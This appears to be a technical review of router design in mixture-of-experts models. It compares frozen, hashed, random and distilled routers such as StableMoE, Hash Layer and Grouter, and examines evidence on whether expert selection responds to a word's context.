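Replacing a router with an imperfect copy can lower accuracy. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an image classifier with eight experts. Accuracy was 80.19 per cent when a large pretrained network did the routing, but fell to 74.84 per cent when a small router trained to imitate that network took over after training. Ordinary learned routing reached 77.39 per cent. The experts in that test had never trained with the imitating router, whereas StableMoE's experts had at least 30,000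 steps to adapt to the distilled router's mistakes, so poor copying should do less damage in StableMoE.

Alternatively, sending every occurrence of a token ID to one expert may have a benefit that offsets the loss of context. If a rare word appears 100 times and a contextual router sends 70 occurrences to one expert and 30 to another, neither expert learns from all 100. Measuring how often each distilled router agreed with the original on new text would help separate these explanations. If the signal was weak, the Transformer routers should agree with the original less often than the word-embedding router does. If they agreed more often and the model still did no better, copying the contextual part of the routing would have had little value in this setting.

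### Do the gains carry over to other models?

StableMoE worked best in an architecture that is now unusual. Its experts at base size are stacks of three feed-forward networks, all at one depth in the middle of the model, so a single selection determines all three. The position of this layer mattered far more than freezing:

| Position of the expert networks | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Stacked in the middle | 19.28 |
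| Stacked after the last block | 19.55 |
| Spread over three depths | 20.56 |
| Stacked before the first block | 22.82 |

Spreading the experts over several depths, as OLMoE and most recent models do, raised StableMoE's validation perplexity by 1.28. It is unclear whether freezing caused any of that increase, because there is no unfrozen version of the same layout to compare with. Placing the experts before the first block left StableMoE little better than the dense model, which had a validation perplexity of 23.02. Attention has not added any context at that point, so the experts can do little more than enlarge the token embeddings. StableMoE can apparently select experts without using context, but the experts still need context in their input.

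The models are also small, with at most 3.6 billion parameters, and they use one expert per token. In a model that uses eight experts per token, changing one affects only part of the layer's output, so fluctuation may do less harm, which would make freezing less useful.

Later reruns by other researchers found little or no advantage over ordinary learned routing. *S2MoE* (Do, Le and Tran, 2025) compared the two methods on four text datasets, using a small four-layer model. With two experts active at test time, StableMoE had a perplexity of 29.97 against 30.16 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but 58.25 against 58.00 on the One Billion Word dataset. Across the four datasets, each tested with five different numbers of active experts, StableMoE did better in five comparisons, worse in eight and equally well in seven. These 20 comparisons show no consistent gain, though they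 are not independent, because the same model can be tested with different numbers of active experts.

Xu, Hu and colleagues reran StableMoE in a more modern design with 550 million parameters, again using the first 10 per cent of training for stage 1. They identify a learned router with a balancing loss and a z-loss as their strongest baseline, so StableMoE ranked below it. Both reruns compared StableMoE with other complete methods, not with an unfrozen version of itself, so freezing could still have helped it.

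Other researchers have tried to reduce fluctuation without fixing the assignments. Nguyen and colleagues let similar tokens influence each other's routing. Kada and colleagues object that a frozen router cannot adapt as the model's internal representations develop, so they use a pretrained network to guide the router while it continues to learn. Their image classifier reached 78.13 per cent accuracy when the guidance stopped halfway through training, 77.81 per cent when it continued to the end, and 77.39 per cent without guidance. The differences are small, and the pretrained network supplies knowledge as well as stability. But the better schedule constrained the router more early in training and less later, which is the reverse of StableMoE's schedule.

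## What happens when routing is fixed from the start?

StableMoE trains its router for the first tenth of training and then freezes it, so it only indirectly tests whether the router needs to learn at all. Other researchers have fixed all or part of the routing before training begins, using a table of token IDs, a random router or a router copied from a finished model. The fixed version often did about as well as a learned router or better. But the experts in these models still receive context, and in some of the models the router does too.

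### A table from token IDs to experts

Hash Layer, one of the designs that Dai and colleagues compared with StableMoE, has no router to train. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, assigned every entry in the vocabulary to one expert before training and kept the assignment to the end. If $b(x)$ is the expert listed for token ID $x$, the layer's output is

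$$y = E_{b(x)}(h)$$

The expert still processes the hidden state $h$, which contains context, but the choice of expert does not depend on that context. The original design also has no gate value or load-balancing loss.

A random table loads the experts unevenly because a few token IDs make up much of any text, so Roller and colleagues also built a balanced table. They went through the token IDs from most to least frequent and gave each one to the expert with the smallest load so far. With four experts, if the four most common IDs make up 10, 6, 5 and 4 per cent of the text, each goes to a different expert, and the fifth ID goes to the expert with the 4 per cent load.

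Most of the tests used a model with 11 decoder layers, trained on Reddit discussions with a small vocabulary of 8,008 entries. The table lists validation perplexities for the balanced routing table and for Switch's learned router. The dense model had a perplexity of 24.90.

| Expert layers and experts per layer | Switch | Hash Layer |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 16 experts | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| One layer, 32 experts | 23.79 | 23.58 |
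| One layer, 64 experts | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| One layer, 128 experts | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Five layers, 16 experts each | 23.00 | 23.21 |

With 64 experts, the fixed table had a prediction loss 0.021 lower than Switch. Roller and colleagues suggest that many divisions of the vocabulary work well when there are many experts, so learning to route matters less. Switch did better in the only model with several expert layers. That layout is the closest to current practice, but each layer had only 16 experts.

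A hybrid tested by Roller and colleagues helps explain the gap. It kept Switch's learned router but replaced the router's hidden-state input with a separate embedding of the token ID. Perplexity with 64 experts fell from 23.65 to 23.43, so the router did slightly better without context. The fixed table's perplexity was another 0.27 lower. Assignments that change during training could explain that remaining difference, but so could the load-balancing loss, which Switch needs and Hash Layer does not. Without it, Switch's perplexity was 24.80, barely better than the dense model's.

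The result also depends on the tokenizer. On Wikipedia text, Hash Layer beat Switch with a vocabulary of 8,008 entries (11.58 against 11.67) but lost with one of 267,739 (32.32 against 31.76). A larger vocabulary contains more rare entries, and random assignment does not help an expert learn about a rare word from similar ones.

In a larger test with 4.5 billion parameters, Hash Layer stayed ahead of BASE Layer throughout the 40,000-step run. Roller and colleagues think Hash Layer's experts could specialise sooner, and they attribute BASE Layer's mild instability late in training to shifting assignments. More recently, Xu and colleagues reran Hash Layer for *Grouter*, with 128 experts and eight active per token. It did worse than their best learned router, even though they had added a small network to give the selected experts adjustable weights.

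### Tables that use neighbouring tokens

Roller and colleagues also tried fixed rules that used other information to select one of the 64 experts.

| What determines the expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens spread over different experts | 23.17 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens grouped together | 23.90 |
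| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Current and previous token | 24.19 |
| Another model's prediction of the next token | 25.02 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| The actual next token | 1.97 |

Adding the previous token made the table worse, but this is a poor test of whether context helps routing. The rule treats every pair of tokens as a separate entry, so it may send "a match" and "the match" to unrelated experts even when "match" means the same thing in both. Each expert then receives only some of a word's occurrences, selected by a preceding token that is often a poor guide to the word's meaning. A useful contextual router would separate the sporting "match" from the one that lights a fire and route each meaning consistently.

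Grouping similar tokens also did worse than assigning them at random. Roller and colleagues propose that experts are most useful for fine distinctions, which are easier to learn if similar tokens use different parameters. That would put learned routers at a disadvantage, since they tend to group similar tokens. Uneven load may have contributed to the result, because the clustering algorithm does not equalise group sizes, but a random table is also uneven and lost very little performance.

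The perplexity of 1.97 doesn't show how well a real router could do, because the choice of expert narrowed the next token to about 125 of 8,008 possibilities. A choice among 64 experts can convey at most $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$ nats, so this information could account for the entire 2.54-nat reduction in loss from the dense model. A fixed router that reads text the model has yet to predict can therefore greatly lower the loss without dividing the work among the experts any better.

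### A random router that never learns

Freezing an ordinary router fixes only its matrix, not every selection as a table does. Suppose two experts have the frozen rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A token with the hidden state (0.6, 0.5) goes to the first expert, but if training changes the hidden state to (0.5, 0.6), the token goes to the second. The rest of the model can therefore learn to produce hidden states that a random router sends to suitable experts.

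Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, tested a router frozen at its random starting values in a small GPT-2 model with four experts in every layer, two of them active. In separate runs, they drew new random values for the router at every step. They tested both versions with token-level routing and with sequence-level routing, which sends a whole stretch of text to the same experts. Training covered about 6 billion tokens. The first three columns of figures are validation perplexities.

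| Training text and routing level | Learned | Frozen | New random router each step | Loss of frozen minus learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in four languages, token | 9.907 | 9.810 | 11.752 | −0.010 |
| Wikipedia in four languages, sequence | 10.666 | 10.601 | 11.685 | −0.006 |
| English web text, token | 22.632 | 22.687 | 26.879 | +0.002 |
| English web text, sequence | 24.980 | 24.590 | 26.429 | −0.016 |

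The frozen router did slightly better in three of the four comparisons. These are single runs, so the differences are too small to rank the two methods, but they make a large benefit from training the router's own parameters unlikely. Constantly changing the router was far more harmful than freezing it. With token-level routing, it raised the loss by about 0.17 compared with learned routing. On the English text, it did even worse than a dense model with a single feed-forward network per layer (perplexity 26.195).

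Consistency therefore mattered much more here than learning the router's matrix. But a layer with four experts offers only six possible pairs, so the test is weak evidence about models that choose eight experts from 64 or 128. Fan and colleagues also didn't require the selections to stay fixed. Measuring saturation in the frozen runs would show how much changes in the hidden states moved tokens between experts.

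Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that a random linear router can spread tokens over the experts without training if the tokens' hidden states are diverse. The router then gives tokens different scores, whereas very similar hidden states lead it to make similar selections. Spreading tokens evenly does not guarantee that experts specialise usefully, but in the sequence-level models of Fan and colleagues, frozen and learned routers produced similar, weak patterns of specialisation by topic.

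Fan and colleagues tried an obvious human classification, assigning experts by language, with a single choice of expert for the whole model. Perplexity was 11.716, worse than the 11.605 reached when a router learned the choice. Both did much worse than the models in which each layer had its own router.

### How Grouter copies routing from a finished model

Grouter replaces the random assignment with one that Xu and colleagues copied from a trained source model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A small network learns to reproduce this assignment directly from the token sequence. It consists of an embedding, three Transformer encoder blocks and a final linear layer that produces the expert scores. The network has 60 million parameters, 50 million of them in the embedding, and trains on 2.6 billion tokens.

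The new model may have a different number of experts from the source. To reduce the number, Xu and colleagues count how often each pair of source experts processes the same token and merge experts that often do so. A merged expert's score is the sum of its members' scores. If four experts have scores of 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, merging the first two and the last two gives scores of 3.0 and −0.5.

To add experts, the method finds tokens whose highest score is unusually low, clusters the router's internal vectors for those tokens, and uses the cluster centres as rows for the new experts. It then removes whatever the new rows share with the existing ones, so that the new experts do not duplicate the old ones.

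The copied router can overload some experts when the new training data differ from the source model's data. Briefly training only the final layer of the small network with a balancing loss, on 50 million tokens, corrects this. Without this step, the load was severely uneven, although the prediction loss was almost the same.

After that, the router stays frozen, and every expert layer of the new model uses the same set of selections. Roller and colleagues found that sharing a table across five layers raised perplexity from 23.21 to 23.74. Sharing may raise perplexity less in Grouter, because two tokens that have one of their eight experts in common can still differ in the other seven.

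Because the selections depend only on the text, Xu and colleagues can compute them before training and store them with the data. They also use the selections to place experts and texts on processors so as to reduce communication. This raised training throughput by 33.5 per cent on one machine, 19.3 per cent on two and 15.5 per cent on four, compared with ordinary learned routing. These gains come from knowing the selections in advance, so any router that does not depend on the model's hidden states could allow similar gains.

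### Is Grouter's gain in loss plausible?

In a model with 550 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, Grouter matched the best learned router's final loss with 23.3 per cent of the data, or about 7 billion tokens. At equal amounts of data, its loss was up to 0.85 lower. It also beat StableMoE and Hash Layer. Results for larger and differently designed models were similar:

| Model | Experts (active) | Training tokens | Loss, learned router | Loss, Grouter | Reduction |
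|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-GPT-OSS | 32 (4) | 30 billion | 3.346 | 2.940 | 0.406 |
| Mini-DS-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 30 billion | 3.057 | 2.469 | 0.588 |
| Mini-Qwen3 | 128 (8) | 50 billion | 2.740 | 1.763 | 0.977 |

These reductions are very large. The last one is equivalent to perplexity falling from 15.5 to 5.8. It would be surprising if better assignments alone produced a reduction six times as large as the one from adding experts to a dense model in the StableMoE experiments.

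Part of the gain could come from hints about the next token, since an encoder normally reads later text too. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as capturing global context and tested decoders as a separate option, which suggests that the encoder is not restricted to earlier tokens. If later tokens influence the selections, the new model can learn to use the selections as clues to the next token, as a model did with Roller and colleagues' table based on the actual next token. The hints would need to supply about 1.4 bits per token to produce a reduction of 0.977, and a choice of eight experts from 128 can carry up to 40 bits. Consistent with this explanation, the gain is largest in the models with the most possible selections, although those with fewer experts needed merging, which may have damaged the copied routing.

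There is also evidence against a large leak. The source model's router uses only earlier text, so later tokens would have done little to help the small network copy it. In the comparison of router designs after 10 billion tokens, the encoder's loss was 3.318, only 0.024 below that of a similar decoder. But the same kind of model reached 2.469 after 30 billion tokens in the main experiment. That drop of 0.85 is much larger than tripling the training text would normally produce. The model may have needed a longer run to learn to exploit weak hints.

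Xu and colleagues regard better benchmark results as confirmation that the lower loss reflects greater ability. Mini-Qwen3 gained an average of 2.80 points on six benchmarks, and up to 10 points on some tasks. That average is modest for such a large drop in loss. If the benchmarks have the model score supplied answers, the router could also read each answer in full before the model scored it. Repeating the main experiment with a decoder as the router would show whether the lower loss reflects greater ability, as would comparing losses on text that the router receives one token at a time.

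Grouter's gradients showed none of the spikes in size that occurred with learned routing. Hash Layer also fixes its routing but had these spikes, so fixed routing alone does not explain Grouter's stability. Xu and colleagues suggest that Grouter groups similar tokens, so that their updates to an expert align and reinforce each other. Roller and colleagues found that grouping similar token IDs made predictions worse, so smoother or larger updates need not mean better specialisation.

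### Does a router need to adapt as the model learns?

Xu and colleagues justify fixed routing by comparing the gradient an expert receives during ordinary training, $\nabla_t$, with the one it would receive under the best routing, $\nabla_t^*$. They define the total cost of learning both together as

$$E = \sum_t \left\| \nabla_t - \nabla_t^* \right\|$$

This assumes that one routing is best throughout training and that another model's final router comes close to it. The formula adds up differences between updates, which does not establish that following the final routing from the first step leads to a better model. The experts might learn more from a different routing early in training.

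Kada and colleagues dispute that assumption for image classifiers, in which the tokens are small patches of an image. They object that a frozen router cannot adapt, so they guide the router instead. A second router, attached to the intermediate layers of a frozen pretrained network, learns to make confident and balanced selections. Training penalizes the new model's own router for deviating from these selections, but that router still reads the new model's hidden states and can learn from the classification error.

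With one active expert per patch, guided routing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.85 to 78.78 per cent in the smallest model and from 83.97 to 85.46 per cent in the largest. Routing also settled sooner. Within 50 epochs, guided models matched their final selections for over 70 per cent of patches, while ordinary models still differed from theirs for about 40 per cent of patches halfway through training. After later training on a smaller dataset, the guided model's selections were unchanged for 73.75 per cent of patches, compared with 50.56 per cent for the ordinary model.

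The experiments partly support the objection. When Kada and colleagues guided routing with the pretrained network's last layer, accuracy was 75.83 per cent, compared with 77.39 per cent for the unguided model. Routing that suits one network's representations can therefore harm another network. In the smallest model's deepest expert layer, the guided router followed the pretrained one for only 53 per cent of patches.

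However, a router trained only to imitate the guidance reached 77.83 per cent, practically the same as the 77.81 per cent for a router trained on both the guidance and the classification error. As with the frozen random router, training the router on the task seems to have added little, perhaps because the rest of the model could adapt to the router. Neither comparison directly tests whether fixing the router helps. Researchers could test this by starting two models with the same copied router, freezing it in one and letting it continue to learn in the other.

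### Removing the router after the warm-up

Xue and colleagues proposed in the OpenMoE paper that the trainable router be removed after warm-up, since the experts for each token ID seemed to be settled by then. StableMoE had already tested a version of this idea, but only in short runs, and Xu and colleagues' rerun was similarly small. No one appears to have published a test at OpenMoE's scale.

A small test may miss the main risk, which is that rare entries get fixed experts based on few examples. A table copied after 2,000 steps at OpenMoE's batch size would reflect about 4 billion tokens. An entry that makes up one ten-millionth of the text would appear about 400 times in that sample and 100,000 times by the end of a trillion tokens, but its experts would still depend on the first 400 appearances. Freezing the frequent entries early and the rare ones later would be an easy variation to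 test.

### How much does this say about context?

The success of token-ID tables shows that a layer can use many experts well without selecting them by context. This doesn't rule out a benefit from contextual selection, because the competing routers had to learn it under difficult conditions. Switch's router, for example, had to find useful distinctions while its input, its experts and the balancing penalty were all changing. A table avoids those problems, which may more than make up for ignoring context.

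The frozen random router takes the full hidden state as input, so its selections may depend on surrounding words as much as a learned router's do. It therefore provides no evidence against the value of context. A fairer comparison would use two frozen routers of equal quality, only one of which has access to earlier tokens. Xu and colleagues' comparison of router designs comes closest. In it, the decoders with position information beat the better token-ID router by about as much as Hash Layer beat Switch with 64 experts, so the difficulty of learning to use context could easily hide its benefit.

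Average loss may also be the wrong measure. If contextual selection lowers the loss by 0.2 on the 5 per cent of tokens whose meaning is most ambiguous and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by only 0.01. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from random variation between runs, even though the effect on a word like "match" could be large.

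## Can a router that has stopped changing still respond to context?

A router can stop changing early in training and still send "bank" to one expert in "river bank" and to another in "central bank". A router is stable if it sends the same token occurrence to the same expert at two checkpoints, and context-independent if it sends all occurrences of a token ID to the same expert at one checkpoint. It can have either property without the other. Tests on trained models suggest that context influences which expert the router selects, although some of the best-known results lack the comparison needed to show how much.

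### How much does the token ID leave open?

Pick a token occurrence at random from a text. Let $X$ be its token ID and $E$ the expert that the router selects for it at a given checkpoint. The conditional entropy $H(E \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the expert that remains for someone who knows the token ID:

$$H(E \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i \mid x)\,\log_2 p(i \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of tokens in the text with ID $x$, and $p(i \mid x)$ is the share of those tokens that go to expert $i$. With one expert per token, the result ranges from 0 bits, when the token ID determines the expert, to $\log_2 N$, which is 6 bits for 64 experts. In a model that selects several experts per token, $E$ can stand for the whole set.

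The table gives an invented example of each mixed case.

| Token occurrence | Expert at earlier checkpoint | Expert at later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" (of a river) | 3 | 3 |
| "bank" (for money) | 7 | 7 |
| "ed" in "preferred" | 1 | 4 |
| "ed" in "led" | 1 | 4 |

Routing for "bank" is perfectly stable, but if both meanings are equally common, the token ID leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the expert at each checkpoint. Routing for "ed" is unstable, because every occurrence has moved from expert 1 to expert 4, yet the token ID leaves no uncertainty at each checkpoint. Saturation therefore cannot show whether a router uses context.

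The value of $H(E \mid X)$ can be low even when context is important. If 90 per cent of the occurrences of "bank" are about money, $H(E \mid X)$ for the router in the table is only 0.47 bits, although the meaning still determines the expert every time.

A high value can also mislead. In a decoder without added noise, the selected expert depends only on the token ID and the preceding text, so any remaining uncertainty comes from context in a broad sense. But this includes the token's position and small differences that happen to tip a near-tie between two experts. To isolate the effect of meaning, let $M$ be the meaning of the word and calculate how much it reduces the uncertainty:

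$$I(E; M \mid X) = H(E \mid X) - H(E \mid X, M)$$

For "bank" in the table, this is the full 1 bit. If each meaning were instead split evenly between experts 3 and 7, $H(E \mid X)$ would still be 1 bit, but knowing the meaning would not help predict the expert. An experiment therefore has to compare pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses with pairs that use it in the same sense.

### Frozen weights and frozen assignments

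Every finished model has frozen router weights when people use it, but its expert selections can still vary with context, as they can with a frozen random router. Context loses all influence on the selection only if the assignments themselves are frozen by token ID, as in Hash Layer's table or StableMoE's distilled router. In early fixation in an ordinary model, by contrast, training keeps updating the router's matrix, but the selections for given token occurrences change little. The settled rule may still depend on context. It could be "send 'bank' to expert 3" or "send 'bank' to expert 3 when the text is about rivers".

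Even if the selection ignores context, the hidden state that the expert receives and, in most designs, the gate value still depend on it.

Zhou and colleagues found signs that the first of these matters in practice. They ranked the neurons inside the experts of six finished models by importance for different kinds of text, such as medicine, mathematics and code, and kept the top 6.25 per cent in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Most of this gap remained when the comparison covered only token IDs that occur in every kind of text, which suggests that differences in vocabulary are not the main cause. Routing contributes to the gap, since the importance score includes the gate value, but a separate check showed more variation between subjects than routing alone could produce.

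Experts can also keep changing internally after the routing load has settled. Zhou and colleagues looked for intervals in pretraining when at most 5 per cent of the load moved between experts and the correlation between the old and new neuron rankings was below 0.90. They selected these intervals using one set of texts and checked them on another, where 209 of 240 in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. Individual tokens may still have switched experts while the load stayed steady, but the results make it plausible that an expert can keep learning to distinguish the uses of a word after the router has stopped changing where it sends that word.

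### The token-ID finding in OpenMoE

Xue and colleagues looked at a few token IDs they considered representative, including "ed" and "an", and found that OpenMoE routed each one to only a few experts. They introduced the term "context-independent specialisation" for this pattern. Related words also tended to share experts. "Have", "has" and "had" were all among the most frequent tokens of expert 30, and "can", "will" and "would" were among those of expert 31.

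The same analysis showed how token IDs can make an expert appear to specialise in a subject. Expert 21 seemed to specialise in code and mathematics, but its most frequent tokens included the equals sign, "and" and line breaks. A router that used only token IDs would also send more code to that expert. Differences in routing between subjects are therefore weak evidence of context sensitivity unless the comparison holds the token ID constant.

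Even if a token ID goes to only "a few experts", its routing may not be fixed "regardless of context". OpenMoE selects two experts per token, so a token ID that uses four experts equally often could combine them in six different pairs, and context could determine up to 2.6 bits of that choice. "Ed" was among the most frequent tokens of both expert 30 and expert 31, but the pooled plots can't show whether most occurrences used both experts or different occurrences used different ones.

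The choice of tokens also favours the conclusion, because "ed" and "an" have little meaning of their own for the surrounding text to alter. A word such as "bank" would be a harder test. Xue and colleagues did check other token IDs by plotting the standard deviation of their routing decisions. This can show whether a token's occurrences are spread unevenly over the experts, but not whether the spread depends on what the token means in context.

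They also found that routing varied somewhat with a token's position in the text, and that tokens at neighbouring positions tended to go to similar experts. If the token ID alone decided the expert, routing could vary with position only because different tokens tend to appear in different places. Comparing how the same token ID is routed at different positions would show whether position itself affects routing.

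### Do different meanings of a word use different experts?

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested the claim with word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They used Switch models with 8 to 128 experts per layer and one active expert per token. These models have an encoder, which reads a text with some stretches masked, and a decoder, which generates the missing stretches. For each pair, they calculated how similar the two words' gate values were across all experts, then correlated this similarity with the human ratings. They did this once with the words alone and once with the words within the sentences the raters had seen.

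| Experts per layer | Encoder, words alone | Encoder, in context | Decoder, words alone | Decoder, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

In the encoder, context raised the correlation at every size. In the decoder, it made almost no difference on average, because a large drop in the model with 32 experts offset clear increases in the two models with more. Without the 32-expert model, the decoder's average would rise from 0.19 to 0.25. With one model of each size, it is hard to tell whether the drop came from the number of experts or from chance in that model's training.

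Only 8 per cent of the pairs in this dataset consist of the same word twice, so the correlations come mostly from pairs with different token IDs. To compare uses of the same word, Arnold and colleagues used Words in Context (WiC), in which each pair of sentences shares a word, with either the same meaning or different ones. Routing was more alike when the meaning was the same, but the two groups overlapped considerably, and some words had very similar gate values despite different meanings. In the encoder, the difference between the groups grew over the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell slightly. In the decoder, it was much smaller and roughly constant.

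This comparison includes the same-sense baseline needed to test for meaning, but it covers gate values, not which experts the router selects. Suppose the two leading experts have gate values of 0.6 and 0.3 in one sentence and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. The gate values differ, but the router selects the first expert both times. Some of the context sensitivity that Arnold and colleagues found could therefore affect only how strongly the layer weights an expert's output.

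The gap between encoder and decoder could also have a cause that has little to do with routers. In "the bank of the river", the clue comes after the ambiguous word, so a decoder's router cannot use it when selecting experts for "bank", even if the router is sensitive to context. Arnold and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models that only predict the next word, as most current language models do.

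Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, ran a similar test on three models of that kind. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 experts per token, and the two Mixtral models select two of eight. For 1,000 WiC pairs, they asked the model to define the word in context, supplied the start of a reply that mentioned the word again, and recorded which experts the router selected. They then counted the experts shared by the two sentences in each pair and corrected for chance in the same way as for saturation.

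In all three models, uses of the same word shared fewer experts when the word had different meanings. Averaged over the layers, the difference was statistically significant in each model ($p < 0.001$), and it was largest in the middle layers. This is the best evidence that meaning affects expert selection itself, since the test uses the same word throughout, compares different meanings with a same-meaning baseline, and counts selected experts.

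However, the effect may be smaller in ordinary text than in this set-up. The prompt asks for the word's meaning, so the hidden state is likely to represent that meaning prominently. The model has also processed the whole sentence before the reply begins, so it can use clues that came after the word. Recording which experts the router selects at the word's first appearance would show how much it responds to meaning when the model is only processing the text.

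Olson and colleagues also found a larger difference in larger models, and suggest that sensitivity to meaning appears with scale. Three models are too few to establish this. DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts than Mixtral and went through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and they acknowledge that either could explain the larger difference.

### How much do two uses of "bank" share?

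Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* that 86 per cent of the experts their model used for the token "bank" differed between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". They conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic".

The model has an unusual architecture, with only 76 to 84 million parameters but 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. Each tiny expert measures the hidden state along one direction and adds a vector along another. The router selects four experts, adds their output to the hidden state, and selects again, for three rounds that Ternovtsii and Bilak call hops. They compare the experts at each hop using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of experts two occurrences share divided by the number that either used. Because each occurrence uses four experts, their percentages correspond to whole numbers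 of shared experts.

| Hop | Jaccard overlap | Shared experts | Share of each occurrence's four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.3% | 1 | 25% |
| Second | 14.3% | 1 | 25% |
| Third | 33.3% | 2 | 50% |

The 86 per cent figure is for the first two hops, where the occurrences used seven experts in total, one of which they shared. Router saturation divides by the number of experts per token. By that measure, 75 per cent of the experts differed at those hops and 50 per cent at the third.

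Two random selections of four experts from 1,024 would share 0.016 experts on average. The two uses of "bank" shared one, which is 64 times as many. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that the shared experts mostly handle grammar. The token's identity or grammatical role therefore still had a considerable influence on the selection.

The paper does not report how many experts two uses of "bank" with the same meaning share, so the result cannot show an effect of meaning. If "the central bank" and "a savings bank" also share only one expert, the difference between rivers and money does not explain the low overlap. Such low overlap would not be surprising, because many of a layer's 1,024 tiny experts may have similar functions. For instance, the model has a cluster of 36 experts for small whole numbers. A slight change in the hidden state could replace one such expert with another without much effect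 on the output.

The example shows that routing in this model is not strictly context-independent, since the same word went to different experts in two sentences. But the evidence comes from one pair of phrases, in a model trained on about 14 passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles. Running WiC's same-meaning and different-meaning pairs through the model would show how much of the 86 per cent depends on meaning.

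Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested 15 pairs that each matched a grammatical word with a content word of similar frequency. They found that the router separated the two classes at every layer, which shows that routing reflects more than frequency. The test doesn't show that routing responds to context, because the two words in each pair have different token IDs and a fixed table could separate them just as well.

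### Input tokens and predicted tokens in OLMoE

The measure closest to $H(E \mid X)$ that OLMoE reports is vocabulary specialisation, the share of a token ID's occurrences that go to one particular expert, counting only the expert with the highest score. In layer 7, one of the middle layers, all occurrences of "Sunday" and "Tuesday" went to the same expert, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about the expert. Only 55 per cent of the occurrences of "Therefore" went to the expert most associated with connecting words. If the rest all went to one other expert, the token ID would leave about 1 bit, and if they were spread evenly over the other 63, it would leave 3.7 bits.

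These examples overstate how closely routing follows the token ID, because they come from a list of each expert's most specialised tokens. Some of the perfect scores may also be due to chance, because the developers included token IDs that occurred as few as ten times in the sample. An expert that receives 80 per cent of a token's occurrences overall will receive ten out of ten about 11 per cent of the time, and a large vocabulary provides many chances for this to happen.

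Routing in the later layers can still depend on context, even though vocabulary specialisation was higher there. The developers calculated specialisation for both the input token and the token that the model was about to predict, and in later layers the predicted token was the better guide to which expert the router chose. That prediction depends on the preceding text. If "match" will probably be followed by "and" in one sentence and by a full stop in another, a router that follows the prediction can send the two occurrences to different experts. Its selections would be more consistent for a given next token than for a given current token.

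Specialisation in input tokens is hard to separate from specialisation in predicted tokens when the current token almost determines the next. After "Saudi", the next token is very often "Arabia", so an expert that specialises in predicting "Arabia" will also seem to specialise in "Saudi". One could separate them by estimating how uncertain the choice of expert is for each input token with the predicted token held constant, and then for each predicted token with the input token held constant.

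In OLMoE, the later layers settled earliest in training. Routing in these layers also depends more on the predicted token, and therefore on context, than in earlier layers. This is the most direct sign in a single model that routing can settle early and still respond to context.

This evidence is not conclusive, because many selections in those layers were still changing after the early checkpoints. The selections that settled early could be mostly those determined by token ID, while the context-dependent ones kept changing. Researchers could check this by calculating saturation separately for token occurrences routed to their token ID's most common expert and for those routed elsewhere. If context-dependent selections also settle early, saturation should rise quickly in both groups.

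### Predicting the expert from grammar or meaning

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested how well the experts selected for a token reveal its part of speech (noun, verb and so on). They recorded the experts that each token used in every layer of six models, including OLMoE and Mixtral, and trained a small neural network to predict the part of speech from this path alone. The network was right for 72 to 89 per cent of tokens, depending on the model and on whether the path included all the selected experts or only the top one.

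A rule that always picks the most common part of speech for a word's spelling was right 91 per cent of the time, so routing that depended only on the token ID could have produced results as good as these. Antoine and colleagues showed that paths contain a good deal of grammatical information, but not that any of it comes from context. Showing that would require testing words such as "match", which can be a noun or a verb, and measuring whether the path predicts which one it is. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* comes closer to showing an effect of context, because it reports that colons take different routes according to their grammatical role even though the token ID stays the same.

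Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of phrase. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the features predicted which experts the router selected with an average F1 score of 0.73, far better than statistics on which tokens go to which expert. (An F1 score of 1 means finding every case with no false alarms.) Lasy and colleagues also had a language model describe each expert in words, then tested how well the descriptions predicted when the router selects that expert. Descriptions based on features scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for those based on tokens.

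These results suggest that the token ID misses much of what determines routing, but the comparison somewhat favors the features. They come from the model's internal activations, which hold the same kind of information that the router uses, and some of them may stand for particular words. A description based on an expert's most typical tokens also leaves out most of the vocabulary, so it could score badly even if a complete table of token IDs predicted the expert well. Scoring such a table on new text would measure more fairly how much the token ID explains.

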